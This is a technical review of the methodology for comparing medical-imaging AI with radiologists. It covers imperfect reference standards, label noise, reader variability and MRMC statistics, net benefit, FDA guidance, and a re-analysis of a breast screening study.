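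Discussion can also bring experts into agreement without making them more confident. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts diagnosed 11 patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease. Discussion raised their agreement from 52% to 94%, but their average confidence stayed at about 85%.

Some researchers drop the cases on which a panel disagrees. *Deep learning for the detection of benign and malignant pulmonary nodules* counted a lung nodule if at least three of five radiologists had marked it on a CT scan, and put nodules marked by only one or two on an exclusion list. This keeps doubtful labels out of the results but also removes some of the hardest cases, on which the AI and the comparators might have differed most.

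Labels from existing reports are cheaper because a radiologist has already read the scan for the patient's care. Many training sets get their labels from software that extracts the findings from thousands of reports. But radiologists write reports to answer the referring doctor's question, so they may leave out an old rib fracture that has no bearing on it. If the software treats a finding the report doesn't mention as absent, it labels the patient as having no fracture.

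Researchers can correct only some of the radiologists' reports, but this selection introduces another bias. *The role of computer-assisted radiographer reporting in lung cancer screening programmes* used the original radiologist's report as the starting point for its standard. If a radiographer reported a nodule that the original radiologist had not, another radiologist reviewed the scan. If the radiographer and the original radiologist both missed a nodule, nobody reviewed the scan, and both counted as correct.

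In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, one of the two radiologists who set the standard could see what both human readers and both AI systems had detected. This helps the two radiologists find nodules they would otherwise overlook, but it also makes the standard depend partly on the readings it is used to judge, a problem called incorporation bias.

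### How random label errors shrink the gap

Suppose that 85% of a panel's positive labels and 95% of its negative labels are right. These shares are the panel's positive and negative predictive values, PPV and NPV. The AUROC compares one patient labelled positive with one labelled negative, so each pair contains two labels that may be wrong. If A is the true AUROC, there are four possibilities:

| Positive label | Negative label | Share of pairs | Chance that the patient labelled positive scores higher |
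|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.8075 | A |
| Right | Wrong | 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425 | ½ |
| Wrong | Right | 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.1425 | ½ |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075 | 1 − A |

When one label is wrong, the two patients are both diseased or both healthy, so each is equally likely to score higher. When both labels are wrong, the pair is the wrong way round. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives:

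Observed AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

Here the last factor is 0.85 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.80, so a perfect test has a measured AUROC of 0.90. If an AI has a true AUROC of 0.95 and the radiologists have 0.90, their measured values are 0.86 and 0.82, and the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04. The AI stays ahead because the errors move both values towards 0.5 by the same proportion.

Enriching a test set with diseased patients does not change the AUROC if the reference standard is perfect, but it does if the standard is imperfect, because the standard's PPV and NPV depend on how common the disease is in the set. If a panel has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, its PPV and NPV are both 0.90 when half of the patients have the disease, and a true AUROC of 0.95 appears as 0.86. When only 10% have the disease, the PPV falls to 0.50, the NPV rises to 0.988, and the same AUROC appears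 as 0.72. Researchers could easily mistake this drop for a failure of the AI in ordinary patients.

The formula also applies to training. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with showing that the model with the best AUROC on randomly corrupted labels also has the best AUROC on correct ones. A model trained on radiologists' labels can therefore rank patients better than the radiologists who labelled them, if the radiologists' errors are random and there are enough examples for those errors to cancel out.

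All of this assumes that, among patients with the same true state, the panel's errors are unrelated to the scores. In practice, a panel is most likely to miss a tumour that is hard to see, and so is anyone else who looks at the same image.

### When readers share the panel's mistakes

Errors that the panel shares with one side of the comparison can reverse the result. In this example, three of six patients have a tumour. The panel misses a faint tumour and mistakes an old scar for a tumour. The last three columns show scores from a radiologist with the same habits as the panel, a model trained on biopsy results and a model trained on radiologists' labels.

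| Patient | Truth | Panel | Radiologist | Biopsy-trained model | Label-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear tumour | Diseased | Positive | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| Clear tumour | Diseased | Positive | 80 | 70 | 85 |
| Faint tumour | Diseased | Negative | 20 | 60 | 15 |
| Old scar | Healthy | Positive | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| Normal | Healthy | Negative | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Normal | Healthy | Negative | 10 | 10 | 5 |
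| **AUROC against the truth** | | | 0.778 | 1.000 | 0.778 |
| **AUROC against the panel** | | | 1.000 | 0.778 | 1.000 |

The biopsy-trained model ranks every patient correctly, but when scored against the panel's labels it appears to be 0.222 worse than the radiologist. If the panel had made the same number of errors at random, the model would still have scored higher than the radiologist, 0.667 to 0.593. The model trained on radiologists' labels gets a perfect score because it reproduces the panel's mistakes.

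An example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* shows how large the effect can be. In it, a test detects 80% of infections, and the reference standard detects only half of them but never gives a false positive. If the two miss infections independently, the test's measured sensitivity is still 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, it rises to 96%.

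Errors shared with the reference standard matter less when both tests in a comparison have them. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect standard strongly biased the difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests only when the errors of one test, but not the other, were closely correlated with those of the standard. A comparison of AI with radiologists can easily meet that condition. If the radiologists being compared with the AI trained at the same hospital as the reference panel, they may share its habits, which favours them. A model trained on many thousands of radiologists' labels may match the panel's typical opinion better than any single radiologist does, which favours the AI.

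The panel's labels alone are not enough to determine which effect is larger. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested statistical corrections on simulated data, and all of them performed poorly when the test's errors were correlated with those of the reference standard.

Dental X-rays illustrate the risk of taking labels from the same image the AI receives. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews AI for detecting inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In a study of human cadavers, readers of a single digital X-ray found only 27% of the cases that tissue examination confirmed. Yet 33 of the 44 AI studies in the review took their labels from someone's reading of the same image the AI received, and the source of the labels was unclear in one other.

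One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% when measured against two people's readings of the same X-rays. In another study, which measured it against specialists' readings of CT scans, its sensitivity was 47.9%, compared with 65.3% for clinicians. The studies had different patients and the first included only 60 teeth, so the change of standard may not explain the whole difference. But someone who read only the first study would have no reason to suspect that clinicians might find more disease than the software.

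Alkhattab and Bokhary also calculate what a reported sensitivity would mean if a model simply imitated its human labels. Suppose that it agrees with 90% of the readers' positive labels and 98% of their negative ones, and that the readers themselves find 27% of diseased teeth:

True sensitivity = 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 = 0.26

The second term covers diseased teeth that the readers missed and the model flagged by chance. A real model might flag more or fewer of these teeth, so researchers cannot use this scenario to correct published results.

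### Panels that agree and panels that split

A label from a 5–0 panel vote is usually more reliable than one from a 3–2 vote, but the label alone doesn't show how the panel split. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) took the split into account in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, which compared general-purpose AI models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five other radiologists set the reference labels by majority vote. The models classified each patient as having a given finding or not, and the researchers grouped the results by how many panel members had agreed.

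The table shows F1 scores, the measure used in the CheXNet study, for the radiologists and for Google's Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced. Support devices include tubes and pacemakers.

| Finding | Panel vote | X-rays | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| | 4–1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| | 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Lung opacity | 3–2 | 106 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
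| | 4–1 | 125 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| | 5–0 | 269 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| | 4–1 | 196 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | 5–0 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

Across all 500 X-rays, Gemini 3's F1 score for detecting an enlarged heart was 0.66, only 0.02 below the radiologists'. On the X-rays where the panel was unanimous, it was 0.35 below.

Elangovan and colleagues explain the pattern with a model based on coin tosses. They assume that if three of five panel members say yes, another radiologist has a 60% chance of saying yes too. Even an expert would then match the panel on only 60% of such cases, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The three radiologists came close to this prediction, averaging 63% accuracy on the 3–2 votes and 95% on the unanimous ones. Under the same assumption, a new panel of five would reverse the label in about 32% of the 3–2 cases.

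Gemini 3's small leads on the 3–2 votes are not good evidence of skill. Of the 50 X-rays with a split vote on support devices, 58% had a positive label, so a model that labelled every X-ray positive would get an F1 of 0.73. On the split votes for an enlarged heart, it would get 0.67, the same as Gemini 3. The radiologists had higher accuracy than Gemini 3 in both groups.

The large gap for an enlarged heart is also less certain than it looks, because only about six of the 162 unanimous X-rays had a positive label. There is much stronger evidence that Gemini 3 was much worse than the radiologists at identifying support devices. About 158 of the 345 unanimous X-rays showed a device, and five radiologists are unlikely to all report a device that isn't there.

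Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement whenever experts score poorly overall. This reduces the noise from borderline cases, but it doesn't remove errors that the experts share. If a tumour is so faint that all five panel members miss it, the patient is labelled a unanimous negative, and an AI that finds the tumour is charged with a false positive on a supposedly certain case. Results on unanimous cases also favour human comparators, because these cases are selected for agreement and so are the ones radiologists tend to read alike.

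The analysis of about 200,000 screening mammograms also had no separate radiologist readings to compare with the AI's, so it simulated a radiologist by drawing at random from the opinions that had set the standard. When those opinions all agreed, the simulated radiologist was bound to score 100%.

### Biopsy, CT and follow-up

Tissue examination is the most direct evidence of many diseases, but doctors take tissue only from patients who seem likely to need it. This selection can greatly change the mix of patients. In an example from Alkhattab and Bokhary, 5.6% of 1,611 lesions around tooth roots in a 20-year series had a cause other than disease inside the tooth, compared with 42.4% in a series of 236 surgical biopsies. An AUROC measured on biopsied patients may therefore not apply to everyone who has the scan. It also tends to make the AI look better, as in Gu and colleagues' breast ultrasound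 study, because the healthy patients whom doctors had correctly cleared are missing.

Researchers can check chest X-ray findings against a CT scan taken at about the same time, but CT shows far more than an X-ray does. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, confirmed 3,573 abnormalities on CT and judged that 44.6% of them were not visible on the matching X-ray. For nodules the figure was 75%, mostly because they were small. If an AI found 80% of the visible nodules and none of the others, its sensitivity would be 80% for visible nodules but only 20% for all nodules on CT.

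Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues counted an abnormality as positive only if radiologists agreed by consensus that it was visible. This is reasonable for measuring how often software misses something a radiologist could have seen. But it makes the standard depend on opinion again, and correct detections of abnormalities that people can't see don't count in the AI's favor. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues at least excluded such detections from the analysis. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) used a similar standard at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, and its definition of a false positive seems to include correct detections of abnormalities that the radiologists had judged invisible.

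A study that compares AI with radiologists should therefore report results for all CT findings as well as for the visible ones. Including the invisible findings lowers the sensitivity of both the AI and the radiologists, but if the AI detects some of them, only the results for all findings will show it.

Using CT as the reference also limits which patients a study can include. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* included only patients who had a chest CT during the same visit. Basar and colleagues warn that such patients tend to be sicker or more complicated than the average chest X-ray patient. The time between the X-ray and the CT matters too, because a pneumothorax or a build-up of fluid can change within days. Both CT studies of several findings generally allowed up to 14 days, but only two days for conditions that change quickly.

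Follow-up can fill some of the gaps that biopsy leaves, as it did in PANORAMA for patients without a tissue diagnosis. If the follow-up period is too short, patients with slow-growing cancers are counted as healthy. A period that is too long may include cancers that started after the scan, so the AI and the radiologists are both counted as missing tumours that did not yet exist. Follow-up may also be less thorough for patients whom the original radiologist cleared, which brings back the selective labels problem.

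The outcome also has to match the question. Alkhattab and Bokhary found two studies that labelled dental X-rays by how treatment had turned out three or nine years later. These labels don't depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray, but they test whether a model can predict recovery, not whether it can detect disease.

### Can a panel show that AI is better than the panel?

A panel always agrees with its own labels, so its accuracy against them is 100%. An AI can match the panel under this scoring but cannot beat it, because every disagreement counts as the AI's error, even if a biopsy would have proved the AI right.

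An AI can still beat most individual radiologists, as CheXpert did in the slider experiment. That result means the AI predicted the panel's opinion better than most of the participants did. It would also mean that the AI detected disease better if the panel was usually right and the AI and the participants were equally likely to share the panel's errors.

Researchers need an independent test to find out whether an AI is more accurate than a panel, but they only need to use it on patients the two classify differently. Suppose an AI and a panel each classify 1,000 patients and disagree on 60. The researchers do CT scans on those 60, and the scans support the AI in 40 cases and the panel in 20. The AI and the panel may both be wrong about some of the other 940 patients, but those errors lower their accuracy equally. The AI therefore made 20 fewer errors, and its accuracy is 2 percentage points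 higher.

This method requires a CT scan for all 60 patients, including those no doctor would normally have sent for one. Using only existing CT scans would again select the patients who had looked suspicious. The person reading the CT scans should not know which answer came from the AI. The researchers should report missed tumours and false alarms separately.

### The case for expert consensus

Agarwal and colleagues accept that their panel does not reveal the "ground truth", but argue that it is a suitable target. Patients usually get one radiologist's opinion, and would probably benefit on average if their diagnosis came closer to the joint opinion of several highly experienced ones. The FDA often accepts similar standards when it evaluates medical AI. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Wallsten and Diederich (2001) that an average of several experts' probabilities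 can be highly informative even if some experts are much better than others, as long as they do not systematically lean too high or too low.

Errors in different directions then largely cancel out, but averaging cannot reveal a tumour that the image hides from every expert.

How much this matters depends on what the AI is meant to detect. Alkhattab and Bokhary consider a reading of the same image adequate when the target is a feature of the image, such as a dark area around a tooth root, provided the researchers describe the result as agreement with experts. An unusually wide heart shadow on a chest X-ray is similar, and a panel's careful measurement of it is hard to improve on. Lung cancer is different because a patient can have it even if the whole panel overlooks the tumour.

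## Sampling error and the clinical meaning of an AUROC gap

Even with a perfect reference standard, a study measures the AUROC gap in one sample of patients and radiologists. Repeating the study with different patients and radiologists would give a different gap. Researchers need to know how much of the gap could be due to chance before they ask whether it matters in a clinic.

### Variation between cases and between readers

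Chance differences between cases matter most when few patients have the disease, because one unusually hard case can then change everyone's AUROC. *How Far Has AI Come in Liver Fibrosis Staging?* (2026) compares AI models with two radiologists at grading liver scarring. One of its test sets had 5 positive and 65 negative cases, and the 95% confidence intervals for the radiologists' AUROCs were 0.23 to 0.40 wide. Accuracy was no more informative, since 10 of the 22 reported accuracies were exactly 92.86%, the score for calling all 70 cases negative.

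Readers add variation because some radiologists are more skilled than others. If a study happens to recruit five unusually good ones, the baseline will be too high no matter how many patients' scans they read.

Readers and cases also interact. Two radiologists may be equally good overall, but one may be better at faint masses and the other at small calcium deposits. A different mix of patients would then favor one over the other.

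Recruiting more patients doesn't make up for having too few radiologists. It gives a more precise measurement of the same few people.

### The Obuchowski–Rockette analysis

Obuchowski and Rockette devised a standard method for handling these sources of variation together. It compares two tests that the same radiologists use on the same patients, such as reading with and without AI. Researchers first calculate an AUROC for each reader with each test. They then treat each AUROC as a sum, as *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* sets out:

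AUROCᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The overall level |
| τᵢ | The effect of test i |
| Rⱼ | How much better or worse reader j is than other readers |
| (τR)ᵢⱼ | How much the effect of test i on reader j differs from its usual effect |
| εᵢⱼ | Error from the particular patients in the study |

The errors in the AUROCs are correlated because everyone reads the same patients. If the set contains several very faint tumours, all the AUROCs fall together. An ordinary analysis of variance assumes that errors are unrelated, so the method instead allows for three covariances between errors, as *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* explains. Cov₁ applies to one reader using two tests, Cov₂ to two readers using the same test, and Cov₃ to two readers using different tests.

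Researchers can estimate the sampling error of an AUROC gap from the study's own patients. The jackknife recalculates the AUROCs with one patient left out at a time, and the bootstrap recalculates them on random resamples of the patients. DeLong's method estimates the error from pairs of diseased and healthy patients.

With J readers, the variance of the difference between the two tests' average AUROCs is:

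Variance = (2 ÷ J) × [σ²(τR) + σ²(ε) − Cov₁ + (J − 1) × (Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

The last step is to take the square root of the variance, which gives the standard error, and then use a t distribution to calculate a confidence interval. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, the protocol for a study of fracture detection, specifies this analysis with Hillis's correction to the t distribution's degrees of freedom.

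Rⱼ is missing from the variance formula. A highly skilled reader raises the average for both tests, so differences in general skill cancel out. They don't cancel when researchers compare radiologists with an AI working alone, because the AI's AUROC involves no reader. Adapting the same reasoning to that comparison gives:

Variance of the AUROC gap = s² ÷ J + C

Here s is the standard deviation of the readers' AUROCs, and C is the part of the case error that adding readers does not reduce. C equals Cov₂ plus the variance of the AI's AUROC, minus twice the covariance between the AI's error and a reader's. Comparing readers with AI alone may therefore require more readers than comparing aided with unaided reading.

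### Fixed and random readers

Suppose that five radiologists have AUROCs of 0.79, 0.85, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93, and an AI has 0.90. The radiologists average 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the gap is 0.04. From the readers alone, the standard error is:

0.05 ÷ √5 = 0.022

With only five readers, the t distribution multiplies this by 2.78, so the 95% interval is about ±0.06.

The variation between cases, C, depends on the test set. It is about 0.00026 with 150 diseased and 150 healthy patients, a correlation of 0.5 between two readers' errors, and a correlation of 0.4 between the AI's errors and a reader's. Researchers can treat the readers as fixed, comparing the AI with these five people and allowing only for different patients, or as random, meaning that the five are a sample from a larger population of radiologists.

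| Readers | Question | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Is the AI better than these five? | 0.017 | 0.006 to 0.074 |
| Random | Is the AI better than radiologists like these? | 0.027 | −0.022 to 0.102 |

The AI is significantly better than the five radiologists but not significantly better than radiologists in general. Including the variation between cases increases the standard error, but the random-reader interval is still about ±0.06 because the multiplier falls to 2.26. The multiplier is smaller because part of the variance now comes from 300 patients instead of five readers.

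With unlimited patients and the same five readers, the interval would shrink only to ±0.059. With the original 300 patients and 20 readers who varied as much as those five, it would be ±0.039, just narrow enough to exclude zero.

The choice between treating readers as fixed or random can also change a study's conclusions. In *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations*, five observers graded image quality. The researchers treated them as fixed, citing advice to do so when observers are few or unrepresentative. When they repeated the analysis with random readers, the confidence intervals widened and some differences were no longer significant. A fixed analysis is reasonable with so few observers, provided the conclusion is only about those observers.

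*From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* compared its readers' AUROCs using a version of DeLong's method that accounts for two breasts from the same woman not being independent cases. This deals with variation between cases, but it can't show how a fourth radiologist would have compared with the language models.

### One study, several headlines

The example with five radiologists supports all of these headlines:

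| Summary | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reader | AI ahead by 0.04 | AI outperforms the average radiologist |
| Fixed readers | Interval above zero | AI significantly outperforms five radiologists |
| Random readers | Interval includes zero | No significant difference between AI and radiologists |
| Non-inferiority, margin 0.05 | Lower limit is −0.022 | AI is non-inferior to radiologists |
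| Share of readers beaten | 4 of 5 | AI beats 80% of radiologists |
| Best reader | AI behind by 0.03 | Top radiologist still beats AI |

The best reader in a study is a poor baseline because the top score tends to rise with the number of readers. If radiologists' measured AUROCs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of two will average 0.89 and the best of 20 will average 0.95. An AI with an AUROC of 0.90 would usually beat the best of two but lose to the best of 20.

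The same problem arises when researchers pick the best of many models after seeing the results. *How Far Has AI Come in Liver Fibrosis Staging?* compares both the best and the median AI with the two radiologists, so readers can see the effect of this selection. In one setting, even the best AI had a lower AUROC than the senior radiologist on one of the two grading tasks (0.715 against 0.776).

The share of radiologists an AI beats, such as the 78% in the slider experiment, depends on how much the radiologists' AUROCs vary. If their mean AUROC is 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.05, an AI at 0.90 beats 79% of them. If the standard deviation were 0.02, it would beat 98%, although the gap would still be 0.04. Measuring each radiologist on few cases also spreads out their scores, which brings the share closer to 50%.

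Non-inferiority means the AI is not worse than the radiologists by more than a margin chosen in advance. Researchers test for it by checking whether the lower end of the confidence interval for the gap is above the negative of that margin. In the example, the AI passes with PANORAMA's margin of 0.05 but fails with a margin of 0.02.

An AI can pass a non-inferiority test and still be significantly worse than the radiologists. With a margin of 0.05, this would happen if a very large study found that the AI's AUROC was 0.04 lower, with a confidence interval for the difference from −0.045 to −0.035. The average change in AUROC was 0.05 in the 51 studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed, so this margin allows a deficit as large as the typical gain from a new imaging method in those studies.

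Splitting readers by seniority makes the groups even smaller. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) divided six radiologists into junior, mid-level and senior groups, an average of two per group, and concluded that the AI matched the senior radiologists. The AI's macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over categories) was 52.9%, compared with 51.1% for senior and 46.1% for mid-level radiologists. Two readers provide very little information about the wider population of radiologists. If their AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about ±0.45, counting only the variation between readers.

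### Equal AUROCs and different usefulness

Even an exact AUROC can mislead, because ROC curves with equal areas can cross. For example, an AI and a radiologist might both have an AUROC of 0.85. If the radiologist's suspicion varies more among diseased patients than among healthy ones, the radiologist's curve can start more steeply than the AI's.

| False-positive rate | AI's sensitivity | Radiologist's sensitivity |
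|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

A screening clinic that can accept false alarms in at most 10% of healthy women should prefer the radiologist, because the AI's sensitivity reaches the radiologist's only at false-positive rates above about 26%.

The partial AUROC measures the area under the curve over a chosen range of false-positive rates. Between 0 and 0.10, the largest possible area is 0.100; the AI scores 0.040 and the radiologist 0.056. Researchers should choose the range before they see the results, since a different range could reverse the ranking. A partial area also doesn't account for how common the disease is or how harmful each error would be.

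Net benefit, the measure that Halligan and colleagues prefer, takes both into account. The usual formula is:

Net benefit = prevalence × sensitivity − w × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

The weight w is the harm of one false alarm divided by the benefit of finding one diseased patient. If finding a cancer is worth 100 false alarms, w is 1/100. Net benefit uses the same judgements about harm as the dominance tables, but it gives each option a score that researchers can compare directly. Agreeing on w is the hard part, because patients, doctors and health services may judge the harms differently.

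A higher AUROC also does not always mean better decisions. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, each reader gave a continuous score and decided whether to recall the woman. AI help raised the AUROC modestly but did not significantly change diagnostic accuracy. The readers may have ranked the lumps better without changing enough decisions for the study to detect an effect.

### Mammography at usable thresholds

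Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, study what happens when an AI reads mammograms before a radiologist does. In a "rule-out" arrangement, the AI clears the mammograms it scores lowest, and a radiologist reads only the rest. In a "rule-in" arrangement, the AI recalls the women whose mammograms it scores highest, without needing a radiologist's agreement. They tested their theory on three sets of mammograms, which also allow a comparison of AI and radiologists working separately.

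Two of the sets had only a single operating point for the radiologists. EMBED, from Emory University in Atlanta, supplied 119 images with cancer and 271 without. CSAW-CC, from a hospital in Stockholm, has 873 women with cancer and 7,850 healthy ones. To draw a curve for the radiologists, Mastrianni and colleagues assumed that it had a similar shape to the AI's. The table compares their result with two other ways of getting an AUROC from the same point:

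| Dataset | AI's AUROC | Radiologists, straight lines | Radiologists, equal-variance binormal | Radiologists, published curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBED | 0.789 | 0.766 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| CSAW-CC | 0.91 | 0.775 | 0.877 | 0.85 |

On EMBED, whether the AI or the radiologists perform better depends on the method of comparison. The operating points are enough to show, without an ROC curve, that the radiologists found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the AI at a usable threshold. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 0.763 and a specificity of 0.768, while the AI had a sensitivity of 0.723 at a specificity of 0.70.

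On CSAW-CC, a different AI did better than the radiologists, who found 66% of the cancers, including those diagnosed up to two years after the screening, with a false-positive rate of 0.11. At that rate, a binormal curve with the AI's AUROC gives a sensitivity of 0.75 if the scores for cancers and non-cancers have equal spreads, or about 0.79 with the shape implied by the published curves. The AI therefore seems to keep its lead at the radiologists' false-positive rate, although the exact size of the lead depends on the curve.

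The AI's lead in AUROC also varied with breast density. On CSAW-CC, it rose from 0.029 in the least dense breasts to 0.076 in the densest, so a hospital where many patients have dense breasts could see a lead larger than the overall figure.

The third set came from a reader study at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and gave both a recall decision and a score from 0 to 100. The scores provide enough points for a real ROC curve. Mastrianni and colleagues used only the radiologist with the sixth-highest AUROC, partly to avoid the problems of averaging. That reader had an AUROC of 0.934 from the scores and 0.921 from a fitted curve, and the AI did substantially better. One median reader reasonably illustrates a typical radiologist but doesn't show how much radiologists vary.

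An AI with a lower AUROC can still be useful. Mastrianni and colleagues used EMBED to simulate an AI that clears half of the healthy images before radiologists read the rest. The radiologists' specificity rose from 0.768 to 0.882, while their sensitivity fell from 0.763 to 0.697. If they had reached the same specificity by raising their own threshold for calling an image positive, their sensitivity on the fitted curve would have been about 0.60.

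Net benefit shows whether fewer false alarms are worth the missed cancers. The table applies the EMBED figures to 10,000 women, 40 of them with cancer, as if accuracy per image were the same as accuracy per woman:

| Arrangement | Cancers found | False alarms | Net benefit, w = 1/100 | Net benefit, w = 1/500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 30.5 | 2,311 | 7.4 | 25.9 |
| AI alone, specificity 0.70 | 28.9 | 2,988 | −1.0 | 22.9 |
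| AI rules out, radiologist reads the rest | 27.9 | 1,175 | 16.1 | 25.5 |

Net benefit is the number of cancers found per 10,000 women, minus the weighted false alarms. The AI is a poor replacement for the radiologist whether finding a cancer is worth 100 false alarms or 500. As a filter, it is clearly worthwhile at 100 but slightly harmful at 500, and it breaks even at about 430.

The benefit depends on how the AI's scores relate to the radiologist's. Mastrianni and colleagues prove that ruling out works better when the two agree more on diseased patients and less on healthy ones. This is because agreement on cancers makes the AI less likely to clear one that the radiologist would have caught, while disagreement on healthy women lets it remove more of the radiologist's false alarms. The effects reverse for ruling in. The AUROC gap doesn't capture this relationship because it uses each side's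 scores separately.

The simulations assume that radiologists would keep the same threshold after the AI had removed the least suspicious mammograms. Mastrianni and colleagues consider this unlikely, because radiologists adjust to how common cancer is among the women they see. Measuring the change in threshold would require a trial in a clinic.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers software that marks possible abnormalities for a doctor to check, but not software that only sorts urgent cases or helps diagnose an abnormality already found. Its recommendations are not binding, but regulations require makers of some of these products to show that the software improves readers' performance. Showing that the AI alone outperforms radiologists would not meet that requirement.

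For such studies, the FDA recommends:

- an MRMC design, with a justified number of readers and cases
- readers who represent the intended users, since a few from one clinic may not
- confidence intervals that account for variation between readers and cases, and for uncertainty in the reference standard where appropriate
- a measure based on the ROC curve as part of the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary results
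- plots of the ROC curves, with both fitted and unfitted analyses where possible
- a statistical plan and success criteria set in advance

The FDA says that sensitivity and specificity should come from an explicit clinical decision, such as whether to recall the patient, not from a cutoff applied to the scores afterwards. It also says that the doctors who set the reference standard should not be readers in the study. It accepts the partial AUROC as a possible measure, but sets no general minimum number of readers and no standard non-inferiority margin.

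These recommendations address common gaps in published work. Of the 51 studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed, 21 showed no ROC curve. Only four of the 30 that did included the underlying data points, which readers need to tell how much of the curve is extrapolation. For general reporting rules, the FDA's guidance refers researchers to STARD 2015, a list of essential items for studies of diagnostic accuracy.

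The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices generally, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, distinguishes between testing the software alone and testing the "human-device team". The FDA may put more weight on the software's own performance when a device works more autonomously, but reader studies are typically the main evidence for imaging software that helps doctors decide. In the draft, the FDA also asks developers to report how much clinicians vary when they set the reference standard. In early 2026, the final version was still on the FDA's list of guidance to publish.

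## Published gaps between AI and radiologists, re-examined

Some of the most widely reported comparisons of AI with radiologists come from breast screening, prostate MRI and abdominal CT. Their headline results can't be compared directly, because the researchers collected radiologists' readings in different ways and sometimes measured something other than a difference in AUROC.

### Google's breast screening study

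McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, compared a Google AI with radiologists in two ways. The first used decisions radiologists had already made in the clinic, for 25,856 women in the UK and 3,097 in the US. The second was a reader study with six US radiologists. A woman counted as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months of the mammogram in the UK, or 27 months in the US.

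The radiologists made yes-or-no clinical decisions, so they had operating points but no AUROC. The UK row gives results for the first of the two radiologists who read each mammogram.

| | Radiologists' sensitivity | Radiologists' specificity | AI's sensitivity | AI's specificity | AI's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0.627 | 0.929 | 0.654 | 0.941 | 0.889 |
| US | 0.481 | 0.808 | 0.575 | 0.865 | 0.811 |

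In both countries the AI found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the radiologists, so it did better at a usable threshold, regardless of the rest of the curve. The size of its lead in AUROC is much less clear, because it depends on how the radiologists' AUROC is estimated. For the UK radiologists, the straight-line formula gives 0.778 and the equal-variance binormal model gives 0.897. The AI's AUROC of 0.889 is 0.111 higher than the first estimate and 0.008 lower than the second.

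Neither comparison uses the same method for the AI and the radiologists, because the AI's AUROC of 0.889 comes from its whole curve. A binormal curve through the AI's single operating point would have an AUROC of 0.917. If both AUROCs are calculated from a binormal curve through one point, the AI leads by about 0.02 in the UK and by 0.10 in the US (0.820 against 0.720).

Averaging bias may account for part of that gap. Each human point in the table pools many radiologists, who read different women's mammograms. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer fitted a summary ROC curve to the individual radiologists' clinical decisions, and the average point fell below the curve's 95% confidence interval. Only a few radiologists did worse than that point, and they had read an even smaller share of the cases. The re-analysis gives no AUROC for the curve, so it shows the direction of the error but not its size. An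 error of 0.02 would remove the UK lead, but the US lead is harder to explain by averaging bias.

Other features of the clinical comparison favoured the radiologists. They could see the women's histories and earlier mammograms, whereas the AI received only the current images. Their decisions also determined who had further tests straight away, although the long follow-up would have revealed many of the cancers they missed.

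In the reader study, the six radiologists graded 500 of the US mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. They also had each patient's age, history and any earlier mammograms. Their fitted curves had an average AUROC of 0.625, compared with 0.740 for the AI, a gap of 0.115 (95% confidence interval 0.055 to 0.175).

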